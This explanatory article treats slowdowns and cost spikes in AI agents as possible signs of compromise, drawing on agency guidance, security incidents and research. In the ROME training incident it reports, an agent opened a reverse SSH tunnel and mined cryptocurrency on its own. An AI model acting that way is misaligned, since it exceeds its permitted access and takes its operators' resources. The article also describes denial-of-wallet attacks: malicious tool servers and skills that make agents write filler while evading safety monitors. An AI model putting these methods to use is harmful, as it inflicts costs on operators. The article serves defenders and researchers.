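# Performance degradation in AI agents as a security signal

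## What the warning says and what is being measured

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, memory and permissions, so that it can act towards a goal such as answering a support ticket or patching a server. Its performance has degraded when it becomes slower, more expensive or less accurate than it used to be at the same kind of task. The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a bug, an overload, an outage or a bad update, or it may be a compromise, in which the agent or a component it relies on serves an unauthorised purpose. An operator who sees only the degradation cannot tell which.

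Six national cyber security agencies drew attention to the second possibility on 1 May 2026, when they released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote the document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a short passage on performance monitoring, the agencies note that performance matters for an agent as it does for any system component, and that it is also worth watching because "degraded or unusual performance could indicate compromise of an agent or component" of the system.

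The four recommended practices that follow fit that sentence only loosely. Three of them concern an agent's ability to get round safeguards such as monitors, input filters and human approval. Operators should test for that ability regularly and use the results to strengthen their controls. Performance here means capability rather than speed or cost. Only the fourth practice deals with resource use. In it, the agencies recommend controls "such as rate-limit components to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows". A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that a user or program may use per unit of time. The agencies give no metric, no threshold and no way to tell an attack from a fault, so an operator who wants to act on the warning has to supply all three.

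Some of the missing parts appear elsewhere in the document. Under monitoring and auditing, the agencies recommend anomaly detection that uses rules or behavioural baselines and triggers alerts or pauses. A baseline is the range of a metric recorded for a given kind of task while the operator believes the system is healthy. Under structural risks, they describe sponge attacks, which exhaust a system by making it use too much computing power or memory or make too many calls to other software. In one of their scenarios, a design flaw alone starts a similar overload. They do not connect any of this to the sentence about performance.

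Poor performance may be a sign of compromise, but the warning gives no reason to treat good performance as a sign of safety. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves describe an attacker who uses a compromised agent's legitimate access to steal data or disable defences "while appearing to function normally".

### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final answer or stop. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex to find out why a test fails. OpenAI has published an account of Codex's loop, which InfoQ (2026) summarised.

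The software around the model combines the developer's message and other context into a prompt and sends it to the model. The time for the whole run is measured from this point. The model returns its output as a stream, and the wait before the first piece arrives is the time to first token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by the token. The stream may include reasoning, typically steps in a plan. It may also include a tool call, which is a request to an outside function. Here, that might be a shell command that runs the failing test. The software runs the command and collects the result. This step has its own latency (the time between a request and its response) and uses processor time and memory on whichever machine runs the command.

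The software then adds the reasoning, the tool call and its result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model again. The next few outputs may be requests to open files. A retry is a repeat of a failed call, made by either the software or the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the developer instead of another tool call. Timing stops at that point, and someone can judge the answer.

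Because each model call includes what came before, the prompt grows with every step. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one model call can use. The growth has a simple form. If the opening prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens, the k-th model call reads P + (k − 1)a tokens, and n calls together read

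nP + a·n(n − 1)/2.

If, for illustration, P = 5,000 and a = 1,000, the model reads 95,000 tokens over ten calls and 290,000 over twenty, so doubling the steps roughly triples the tokens. If the tool result after call j contains b extra tokens, the model reads them in each of the n − j remaining calls. An extra 2,000 tokens after the third of twenty calls therefore add 34,000 to the total, or about 12 per cent, even if the added text doesn't affect what the agent does. Real bills usually climb less steeply, because providers often charge less for cached text and agent software may shorten a long context. Even so, a token count is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the task normally takes.

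### Where each metric comes from

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, has drafted common definitions for some of these quantities. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* cover token usage, operation duration, time to the first chunk of output and time per later chunk, all measured in the program that calls the model. They also cover request duration on the model's server. The page is still marked "Development", so the definitions may change. A companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines a span, or timed record, for each call in which the model generates a response or requests a tool call. A run therefore leaves a series of spans, and an investigator can see which step grew longer as well as whether the whole run did.

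The standard does not settle everything an operator would want to record. A fuller list for one run looks like this:

| Metric | Where in the run | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Each model call | Wait between sending the prompt and the first piece of output |
| Latency per step | Each model call and each tool call | Time from the request to the complete response |
| Latency per run | From the request to the final answer or stop | All elapsed time, waits between steps included |
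| Tokens | Each model call, then the sum over the run | Text that the model reads and writes |
| Tool calls | Between model calls | Number, kind and order of requests to outside functions |
| Retries | After a failed model or tool call | Repeated attempts at the same request |
| Processor and memory use | The machine that runs the agent software, the tool or the model | Computing work, whoever ordered it |
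| Cost | The provider's bill, per run, user or key | Tokens and paid tool calls, in money |
| Output quality | The final answer, and intermediate results where possible | How well results meet a stated standard, according to tests, graders or human review |

How long a request appears to take depends on where it is timed. A server's request duration ends with the last byte or the last output token, while the caller's measurement also includes the network and anything on it. If the gap between the two widens, the cause is probably on the path between them. However, an operator who rents a model from a provider may have only the caller's measurement, and cannot see the processors the model runs on. Similarly, the agencies note that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, in which case the operator knows how long a tool took but not what it did.

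Failures need to be counted separately. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's conventions defined time to first token and time per output token only for successful responses, so a chart of those two metrics can look normal while calls fail and retries increase.

Output quality is harder to measure than the other metrics, which are by-products of running the system. Somebody has to set a standard and apply it to every run or a sample. This is worth the effort because outputs are, in the agencies' words, "some of the few concrete data points available for monitoring behaviour". The agencies also point out that agents may take different actions even when prompts appear identical, partly because there is some randomness in how models generate output. This affects every row of the table. Two healthy runs of the same task can differ in steps, tokens and time, so a baseline has to be a range.

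### Why a compromise can change performance

Unauthorised work uses resources. In prompt injection, for example, an agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. If the instructions call for a mailbox search, the agent makes extra tool calls, and their results stay in the prompt for later steps. This increases the number of tool calls and tokens, and probably the cost.

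A program that intercepts messages between an agent and one of its tools has to receive and forward each message, and may also inspect or change it. This takes time, so the latency of that step rises, though the number of tokens may not change. When an input has been altered, as with a falsified document, the agent may run as fast as before and cost no more while its answers get worse. Detecting all of these cases would require more than one metric.

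Any of these effects can also be small. If an attacker changes a recipient in an email that the agent was already going to send, the agent makes no extra tool calls and uses almost no extra tokens. A given delay is also harder to detect in a longer run. Half a second more than doubles the duration of an operation that normally takes a third of a second, but it adds less than 0.2 per cent to a five-minute run, where ordinary variation would hide it unless the operator had timed each step.

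The reasoning is much older than AI agents. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, gave it its classic form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system, so a monitor could detect security violations from abnormal patterns in its usage records. For example, she suggested that a Trojan horse, malicious code planted in a legitimate program or substituted for it, may differ from the real program in its processor time or its input and output activity.

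Anomaly detection still depends on the substantial assumption that misuse differs from normal use in something the operator records. That assumption leaves open how often innocent use looks abnormal, which matters a great deal to whoever has to answer the alarms.

### Berkeley in 1986 and XZ Utils in 2024

In August 1986 the accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California could not balance its books. The error was 75 cents, according to *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* (Los Angeles Times, March 1989). Clifford Stoll, an astronomer then working at the laboratory, explains in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) that someone had added a new account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center reported that somebody from the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers. Staff removed the account, but the problem remained.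 They then detected someone acting as a system manager and trying to modify the accounting records. Over the next ten months they watched this intruder attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30.

The first sign of the intrusion at Berkeley was a mismatch in a usage record, not a slowdown. The mismatch was weak evidence on its own, and it became important because of the outside complaint and because the staff kept looking. Other records went unused for longer. The intruder had been dialling out through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, whose telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. The bills helped to show that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed them, but the contractor tightened access to its modems only after the laboratory alerted it.

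Stoll's account also shows how delay can serve as evidence. When the intruder transferred files, the staff timed how long the acknowledgements took to travel back over the network, and later compared these times with measured delays to sites at known distances. The comparison suggested that the intruder was overseas. The measurement was sound, but it baffled the staff at the time because they were wrongly convinced that the intruder was a student from the Berkeley campus.

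The case offers evidence both for and against Denning's assumption. An irregular account did expose the intruder. But Stoll also reports that the intruder disabled accounting and audit trails whenever he could, and that he seemed to prefer stealing existing, unused accounts to creating new ones, apparently because he thought he was less likely to be detected. He was trying to make his misuse look normal or leave no record of it.

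The XZ Utils case is closer to what the six agencies have in mind, because the malicious code itself caused the slowdown. XZ is a widely used data compression package. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, someone using the name Jia Tan gained maintainer-level access to the project and inserted a concealed backdoor. Once an OpenSSH server, the program that accepts remote logins, loaded the altered library, an attacker could run arbitrary code on the machine. The code had reached some testing distributions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed before Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered it in March 2024.

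Freund found the XZ backdoor after noticing unexpected processor use, not slow logins, as the popular version has it. Posting on the Linux news site LWN as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that he was running small benchmarks and wanted the machine quiet. He saw that the login server's processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts failed immediately because of wrong usernames. A profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, led him to the XZ library. He then recalled an odd error from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". Logins had also slowed, but he had not noticed this when logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, timed a rejected login at 0.299 seconds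 before the backdoored library was present and at 0.807 seconds after.

The load was suspicious because it was too high for the work being done, when rejecting a wrong username should take almost no processor time. Monitoring only the client, the program that asked for the login, would not have revealed the extra processor use. In both of Freund's timings the client used 0.202 seconds of processor time in its own code and 0.006 in the operating system. Only the elapsed time changed, because the extra work took place on the server, where the backdoor was parsing tables of function names in memory.

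Freund did not see the slowdown when he first started the server outside its usual service manager, and the backdoor seemed to detect some debugging tools, which he took for countermeasures against analysis. The planted code also caused errors and crashes in some configurations, which were a separate sign of its presence. Whoever was behind the backdoor tried to work around them in the next release of XZ, version 5.6.1.

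## Attacks meant to make an agent slow or expensive

In a resource-exhaustion attack, the attacker's purpose is to make the system use excessive computing time, tokens, calls or money. By contrast, the extra load that exposed the XZ backdoor was a side effect from which the attacker gained nothing.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, calls the weakness behind these attacks unbounded consumption. According to its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an application has this weakness if it lets users run a language model excessively and without control. One possible result is denial of service, in which legitimate users wait longer or get no answer. Another is denial of wallet, in which the attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the owner's bill with a large volume of useless operations, though the service may keep working.

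An operator is more likely to miss a denial-of-wallet attack than one that slows the agent, because users complain about slowness but don't see the bill. SC Media quotes Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, as saying, "Security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards." Singh adds that finance departments rarely review prompts or the design of agents.

The simplest attacks send a flood of requests or very large inputs, and an operator can find them by counting requests and measuring prompt size. Recent research studies a less obvious attack, in which a single ordinary request becomes expensive after the agent has accepted it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) still describes the field as emerging.

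### Extra work inside one model call

The idea is older than AI agents. A sponge example is an input crafted to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. The term comes from *Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks*, which OWASP lists as a reference. The six agencies use "sponge attack" more broadly.

Language models are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they generate output one token at a time, so a longer output takes more computing time. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) describes Engorgio, one of the earlier attacks, as using prompts optimised to stop the model from ending its answer. Another, Auto-DoS, needs no access to the model's internals. In the metrics, such an attack would appear as one model call with a prompt of normal length and a very long output. The number of tool calls might not change. The output is also often off topic, so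 anyone who reads it will probably notice.

OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2025, is harder to notice. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a document that the model will retrieve. The model reasons through the decoy before answering the user's actual question, so its reasoning gets longer, but the answer can still be correct and of the usual length. An operator would not see the attack in a chart of answer length, but would see a longer wait before the answer begins and, if the token count includes reasoning, more output tokens.

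In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran OverThink as a comparison for their own attack. With Qwen-3-32B, the average output rose from 638 to 8,743 tokens per request on one set of tasks. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, a response would take almost three minutes instead of 13 seconds. With Llama-3.3-70B, the output rose only from 260 to 389 tokens, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The tasks involved no document retrieval, so Zhou and colleagues departed from the original attack by putting the decoy in the user's request.

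If a model call can produce at most M tokens, none of these attacks can waste more than M output tokens in that call.

### Extra work across a chain of tool calls

An attacker who can get the agent to make n long calls raises the bound from M to nM, and Zhou and colleagues designed their attack to do this. Their attacker controls one tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker cannot change the model, the agent's software or the user's request, and the server does nothing until the agent has a legitimate reason to call it.

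The attacker changes only the descriptions of the tool's inputs and the messages that the server returns, leaving the tool's name, functions and final result the same. When the agent calls the tool, the server replies that the job is still in progress and requests another call that includes a long stretch of filler. If the agent shortens the filler, the server returns an error and repeats the request. After a set number of rounds, it returns the correct result. Because the model has to write out the filler each time, nearly all the extra output is in the tool calls rather than the answer.

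Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many small changes and explores further from those that work best, to find wording that models would comply with. They tested the attack on six models in a simulator, using 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tool-use tasks. Each request normally needs only one tool. Each model call could produce at most 16,384 tokens. They compared the attack with the unmodified server, OverThink, a version of OverThink spread over several tool calls, and a hand-written malicious server that the search had not refined.

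The table gives the ToolBench results of Zhou and colleagues. A run under attack counts as a success only if the agent both made the long calls and solved the user's task.

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, OverThink | Output tokens, malicious server | Increase over normal | Tasks solved, normal | Attack worked and task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 389 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
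| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 8,743 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 12,580 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 1,453 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 725 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 4,223 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, cost per query increased by up to 658 times. This figure comes from Mistral Large on BFCL and is a ratio of output tokens (57,255 under attack against 87 normally), not a measured cost in money. It is so high partly because the normal output is so short. Seed-32B produced more tokens under attack on the same tasks, 90,298 on average, but its increase was only 95 times because it normally used 950.

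A real bill would also include input tokens, and an agent reads a fair amount of text even for a simple request. Suppose the opening prompt has 5,000 tokens, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the attack takes six tool calls instead of one, and repeated text gets no discount. The bill in the Mistral case would then rise about 50-fold rather than 658-fold.

Six tool calls is a realistic number. Zhou and colleagues gave the multi-call version of OverThink six calls to match their own attack's budget, which implies that each malicious call produced between 9,500 and 15,000 tokens, so none had to exceed the cap of 16,384. In a trace, the operator would see the same tool called several times in a row with very long arguments, followed by a normal answer. The tool might respond quickly, but the model calls that write the arguments would take up the time.

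Measured answer quality could stay close to normal during the attack. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of runs in which the attack worked and the answer was right is only about two percentage points below the normal success rate. The gap is larger for other models, up to 19 points for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, since a run with a correct answer and no long calls also counts as a failed attack. On every model, the operator would have received a correct answer at many times the usual cost in at least three-quarters of runs.

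Whoever runs the hardware would see more. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, energy use rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The KV cache, where the processors keep the text they are working on, was normally less than 1 per cent full but peaked at between 35 and 74 per cent under attack. This slowed other work on the same machines. When Zhou and colleagues ran a harmless workload alongside the attack, its speed fell by about half on average. The agent that slows down may therefore not be the one under attack. An operator who rents a model from a provider would probably see only the slowdown.

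The attack was also hard to detect with the methods Zhou and colleagues tried. A filter for unusual text found nothing in the requests or the server's replies. Prompts that asked the model to check its own behaviour, and separate models that judged whether a run was safe, flagged fewer than 3 per cent of attacked runs, because such monitors look for harmful or suspicious content and the filler has none. Limits on tokens or tool calls reduced the maximum cost, but attacked runs tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

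These results come from a simulator with simple tasks and fixed tool results, and Zhou and colleagues caution that production systems may behave differently. However, the attack also worked without the elaborate search. The hand-written server succeeded less often, but its outputs still averaged about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens.

### Why long runs become expensive

Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens and treated the growth of input as secondary. For an agent that takes many turns, it can matter more. If the opening prompt and each later addition have d tokens, the earlier formula for the tokens that the model reads over n turns simplifies to

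d·n(n + 1)/2.

With d = 1,000 and n = 100, the total is 5.05 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 100,000. The last turn alone processes 100 times as many tokens as the first. An attacker can therefore drive up the total just by adding turns, without adding an unusually large amount of text in any one of them.

In an example from OWASP's 2026 list, quoted by SC Media, an attack raises an agent's cost per turn from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. Each request stays within its limit, but the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars.

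The numbers fit the formula well. If the cost rises by the same amount each turn, 100 turns cost about $25 in total, and ten such sessions cost $250. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 pays for 100,000 tokens, the context size calculated above for turn 100. The first turn uses 200 tokens rather than the 1,000 the formula predicts, presumably because a conversation can open with a short message. A limit on the size or number of requests would not catch this problem, because an operator would have to add up the cost over the session.

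Providers can lower the bill by caching. They keep the processed form of the text at the start of a prompt and charge less for it when the next call begins with the same text. On turn k, the model reads d new tokens and (k − 1)d old ones. If an old token costs a fraction c of the full price, the whole run costs as much as

d·n + c·d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens at full price. With c = 0.1, chosen for illustration, the 100-turn run costs the equivalent of 595,000 tokens, or about 12 per cent of the amount without caching. But the n² term is still there. Doubling the run to 200 turns multiplies the discounted bill by 3.7, compared with almost 4 without the discount.

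### Extra work from an installed skill

A malicious skill can have a more lasting effect than a malicious tool server, which affects a run only when the agent calls it. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, a skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with some code. Dong and Lu built a malicious skill, Clawdrain, and tested it in a complete OpenClaw installation with three commercial models. A preliminary version of their paper appeared in March 2026, and the revised version calculates costs from July 2026 list prices.

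Clawdrain uses much the same trick as the server in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The skill presents itself as a verification procedure and requires several rounds of filler before it releases harmless data, such as news headlines. Real services sometimes require multi-step authentication, so the agent has no obvious reason to refuse. Dong and Lu tried three settings. The mildest required two rounds with a sequence of 50 numbers, and the heaviest required five rounds with 2,000 numbers each.

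The models avoided some of the work. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script early on to produce the filler, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same after writing some of it itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did more trial and error. As a result, no model produced more than 5,333 output tokens, less than a tenth of the average that Zhou and colleagues reported for their optimised server in any attacked condition. Costs still rose, because the models reread their context at each additional step.

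The table compares Dong and Lu's median figures for ordinary requests and the heaviest setting. The costs are upper bounds because they exclude discounts for cached text.

| Model and condition | Uncached input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, normal | 1,251 | 12,086 | 267 | $0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked | 20,474 | 198,223 | 1,273 | $0.286 |
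| DeepSeek V4 Flash, normal | 5,076 | 48,935 | 719 | $0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacked | 7,719 | 147,125 | 3,667 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, normal | 9,113 | 51,480 | 343 | $0.187 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacked | 14,995 | 295,399 | 5,333 | $1.011 |

Total input rose 16.4 times for Gemini, 2.9 times for DeepSeek and 5.1 times for Claude. DeepSeek's input was nearly as large in the mildest setting (149,523 tokens) as in the heaviest (154,844), so the length of the filler made little difference once the model had a script.

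If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the cost of input still rises 16.4-fold for Gemini, but only about 2.3-fold for DeepSeek and 3.1-fold for Claude, because most of the growth for those two is in cached tokens. An operator who charts only uncached input would see it rise by about half for DeepSeek and two-thirds for Claude, and could attribute the increase to a few harder tasks.

These increases are far smaller than the hundredfold ones in the simulator. One experiment measured input and the other measured output. A full installation also reads a lot of text for any request (about 13,000 to 61,000 tokens here), so the same added work makes a smaller proportional difference. The models in the real installation could also write scripts. The two studies cannot show how much each factor contributed, because Dong and Lu measured only the combined effect of the filler, the extra rounds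 and the retries.

Gemini and DeepSeek returned the expected result in every setting. Claude did so in the two milder settings, but in the heaviest it used more than five times its normal input and still failed. Dong and Lu call this a costly failure. An operator would see cost rise and quality fall together, which a bug could just as easily cause.

The attacks also took time. In one successful DeepSeek run, with a variant of the skill that changed the required filler each round, the agent made six more model calls and two more tool calls than in a matched normal run and took about 24 seconds longer. A Gemini run with the plain skill added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. Dong and Lu combine such traces into a score for how well an attack stays hidden:

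stealth = 1 / (1 + Σ wₖΔₖ).

Each Δₖ is the relative increase in model calls, tool calls, retries or elapsed time, and each weight wₖ is how visible that increase is to the user, from 0 to 1. With every weight set to 1, DeepSeek's run scores 0.181 and Gemini's 0.081, so Gemini's larger drain was also easier to see. A wrong answer sets the score to zero, which seems too generous to defenders because many operators don't check every answer.

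The interface also affects how much the user sees. A chat window may show each tool call, a terminal may show only short progress messages, and a scheduled run may show nothing. The activity still appears in logs and usage records.

An installed skill can raise costs even when the agent never uses it. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to the prompt of every model call. If a skill's instructions have 2,000 tokens, a run of 20 calls uses 40,000 more input tokens. The operator would see input tokens rise across unrelated tasks from the day of installation, so a record of when each skill was installed or changed would help find the cause.

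### What OWASP's ranking rests on

Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth in the 2026 list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the new document, reports that the entry now focuses on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. The entry also describes limits on the number of requests as insufficient on their own.

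According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, a co-chair of the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the team had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to successful defences. That may be right, but the same argument could explain a low count for almost any risk.

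Neither OWASP (2026), in its announcement of the list, nor Invicti gives separate vote and data results for unbounded consumption, so its move to sixth place cannot be used to measure how often these attacks happen. Vulnerability databases may also miss many cases of denial of wallet, since a company with an inflated bill has not necessarily found a software flaw to report. Forcepoint simulated an attack in which a poisoned source keeps giving an agent more topics to research, but told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real example.

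## Break-ins that show up as extra load

A break-in can add load to a victim's systems even when the intruder gains nothing from that load, as the XZ backdoor did. The metric that changes depends on what the intruder is doing and whose machine does the work. The extra load may show up on a developer's laptop, on a rented GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), in the account that pays for a model, or in the agent's own run.

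Some intrusions add very little load. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, prompts a coding model to write tools with a range of harmful behaviours. Most of these behaviours, such as harvesting a credential or deleting a file, can finish in moments. The exceptions are hijacking processors or GPUs and deliberately slowing responses.

### The LiteLLM package, 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index that Python tools download packages from. The project's GitHub page had no matching release. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the new version collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a server unrelated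 to LiteLLM.

FutureSearch, a company that offers AI research agents, was the first to report the attack to PyPI. One of its engineers, Callum McMahon, investigated the attack with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published the conversation as FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026).

McMahon got the package indirectly, through a plugin in Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The plugin depended on LiteLLM. When the plugin reconnected that morning, a packaging tool fetched the newest version of LiteLLM, which was six minutes old. FutureSearch's own code repository was safe because its developers had restricted LiteLLM to older versions.

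The malware was in a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts. This file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. Because the second process was also Python, it ran the file again and launched another process, and so on. The stealing script started a further Python process of its own. If every process starts two more, the total after g generations is

2^(g+1) − 1,

which passes 11,000 in the thirteenth generation. McMahon saw about 11,000 processes before he forced the laptop to shut down. Programmers call this a fork bomb, and FutureSearch describes it as a bug in the malware. Copying and uploading some small files would have put little load on the laptop, so without the bug he would probably have noticed nothing.

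FutureSearch's account gives these times, all in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | Somebody uploads the poisoned version to PyPI |
| 10:58 | The Cursor plugin downloads it |
| 11:00 | Cursor takes 6.7 seconds to close its storage, an early sign of load |
| 11:07 | The malware creates a file for a permanent backdoor, but the file stays empty |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the laptop to shut down |
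| 11:13 | He starts to investigate with Claude Code |
| 11:40 | They find the malware in the LiteLLM package |
| 11:58 | A fresh download in an isolated container confirms that PyPI is still distributing it, and McMahon emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes its warning |

McMahon told Claude Code that he had seen thousands of Python commands with encoded text. The agent first blamed an ordinary fault, a runaway loop that was possibly in Claude Code itself. It said the encoding was "not malware" but a common way for programming tools to pass code to Python. Part of its evidence for the loop came from a different shutdown at 01:36 that morning, when McMahon was not at the laptop. He suspected that an overnight system update had caused that shutdown.

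The second explanation, a Cursor update, was more plausible because Cursor had closed all its extensions to apply an update at 10:59, about a minute after the plugin downloaded LiteLLM. The logs also contained an out-of-memory error from a code checker at 09:25. The malware could not have caused that error, because the poisoned version was not yet on PyPI.

The forced shutdown had destroyed most of the diagnostic data, but McMahon had photographed the list of processes with his phone. He typed in the beginning of the encoded text from the photograph, and a search of the installed tools found the same text in the LiteLLM package. The load had shown that something was wrong, but the content of the commands was needed to identify the problem.

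In FutureSearch's timeline, the upload happened at 10:52 and the first Reddit posts appeared 72 minutes later, at 12:04. FutureSearch describes those 72 minutes as the time from the first symptom to public disclosure, but the symptoms began only after the download, so the response was slightly faster than that.

The crash came too late to guarantee that the credentials were safe. Claude Code advised McMahon to assume the malware had already sent them and replace them all. FutureSearch later wrote that the damage to the company was minimal and that no user data had leaked. When McMahon reopened Cursor, the malicious package ran again, and he had to check a second time that the files were gone.

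Metrics from an agent's run would have done little to reveal the malware. It did not need to call a model, so it added no tokens, and the extra processes would have appeared only in a record of what the laptop was running.

### Computing power diverted to other work

Someone who breaks into a machine to use it for their own purposes has good reason to keep it working, so the extra load may be much steadier than the load from a fork bomb, which is easy to notice.

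In *Let It Flow* (2025), Weixun Wang and colleagues describe a case without an intruder. They were training ROME, a model for coding agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

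The team first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a break-in or a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system records and training traces, and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They also saw in the model's logs that the agent had started those actions itself.

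In one episode the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that can let an outside machine past the firewall. It also used GPUs intended for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts asked for neither, and Wang and colleagues attribute both to the training process, with no outside attacker. The case still counts as a compromise in the sense used here because the agent was serving an unauthorised purpose.

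Network alerts exposed the mining. Wang and colleagues write that their first signal came "not from training curves". This is not surprising if the curves plotted reward against training steps, because a run that takes longer per step can produce the same curve. A measure of steps per hour would be more useful. If mining takes a share s of a fully occupied GPU, the legitimate work takes

1/(1 − s)

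times as long, so the loss of a fifth of the GPU makes the work 25 per cent slower. If the GPU would otherwise have been idle, for example while the agent waited for a tool, mining may not slow the work at all. The account of the incident gives neither the share of GPU time lost nor the duration, so there is no way to tell whether performance monitoring would have caught it.

Outside intruders also take computing power, and they can do it without slowing any machine the victim already uses. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* (2026) summarises one case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The intruder stole an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake and used it to enter the company's cloud account. The intruder then requested a higher quota of Nvidia GPUs, started several large machines with 48 virtual processors each, and kept them running at the victim's expense.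 This would have changed the cloud bill and the list of running machines, but the victim's own agents could have run as fast as before.

Google suspects that UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, installed a downloadable AI model inside cloud environments it had already broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. A model running there sends no requests to an outside provider, so a company that monitors only its model usage would see no increase. Investigators had previously found that the group kept its access to some research networks for more than a year.

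### Stolen access to models

Stealing someone else's access to a model is often simpler. A program identifies itself to a model provider with a cloud credential or an API key, a secret string sent with each request. Anyone who has the key or credential can use the model, and its owner gets the bill. In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

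Google and Mandiant warned in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2 November 2026) that LLMjacking can cause large spikes in charges within hours, whereas cryptojacking uses resources gradually. Google says that charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day and that some organisations' total reached $1 million before the thieves lost access (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

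These figures are from severe cases and do not show what a typical victim loses. They are also easy to confuse with the "over $100,000/day" in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024), which was an estimate of what a thief could spend on the most expensive models of the time. Google's 2026 figure describes charges that its investigators observed.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that somebody with stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. That averages at least 17 calls per second at up to $2 each, far more than a short question normally costs. The calls supplied Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service can make a profit at that price only by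 using stolen keys.

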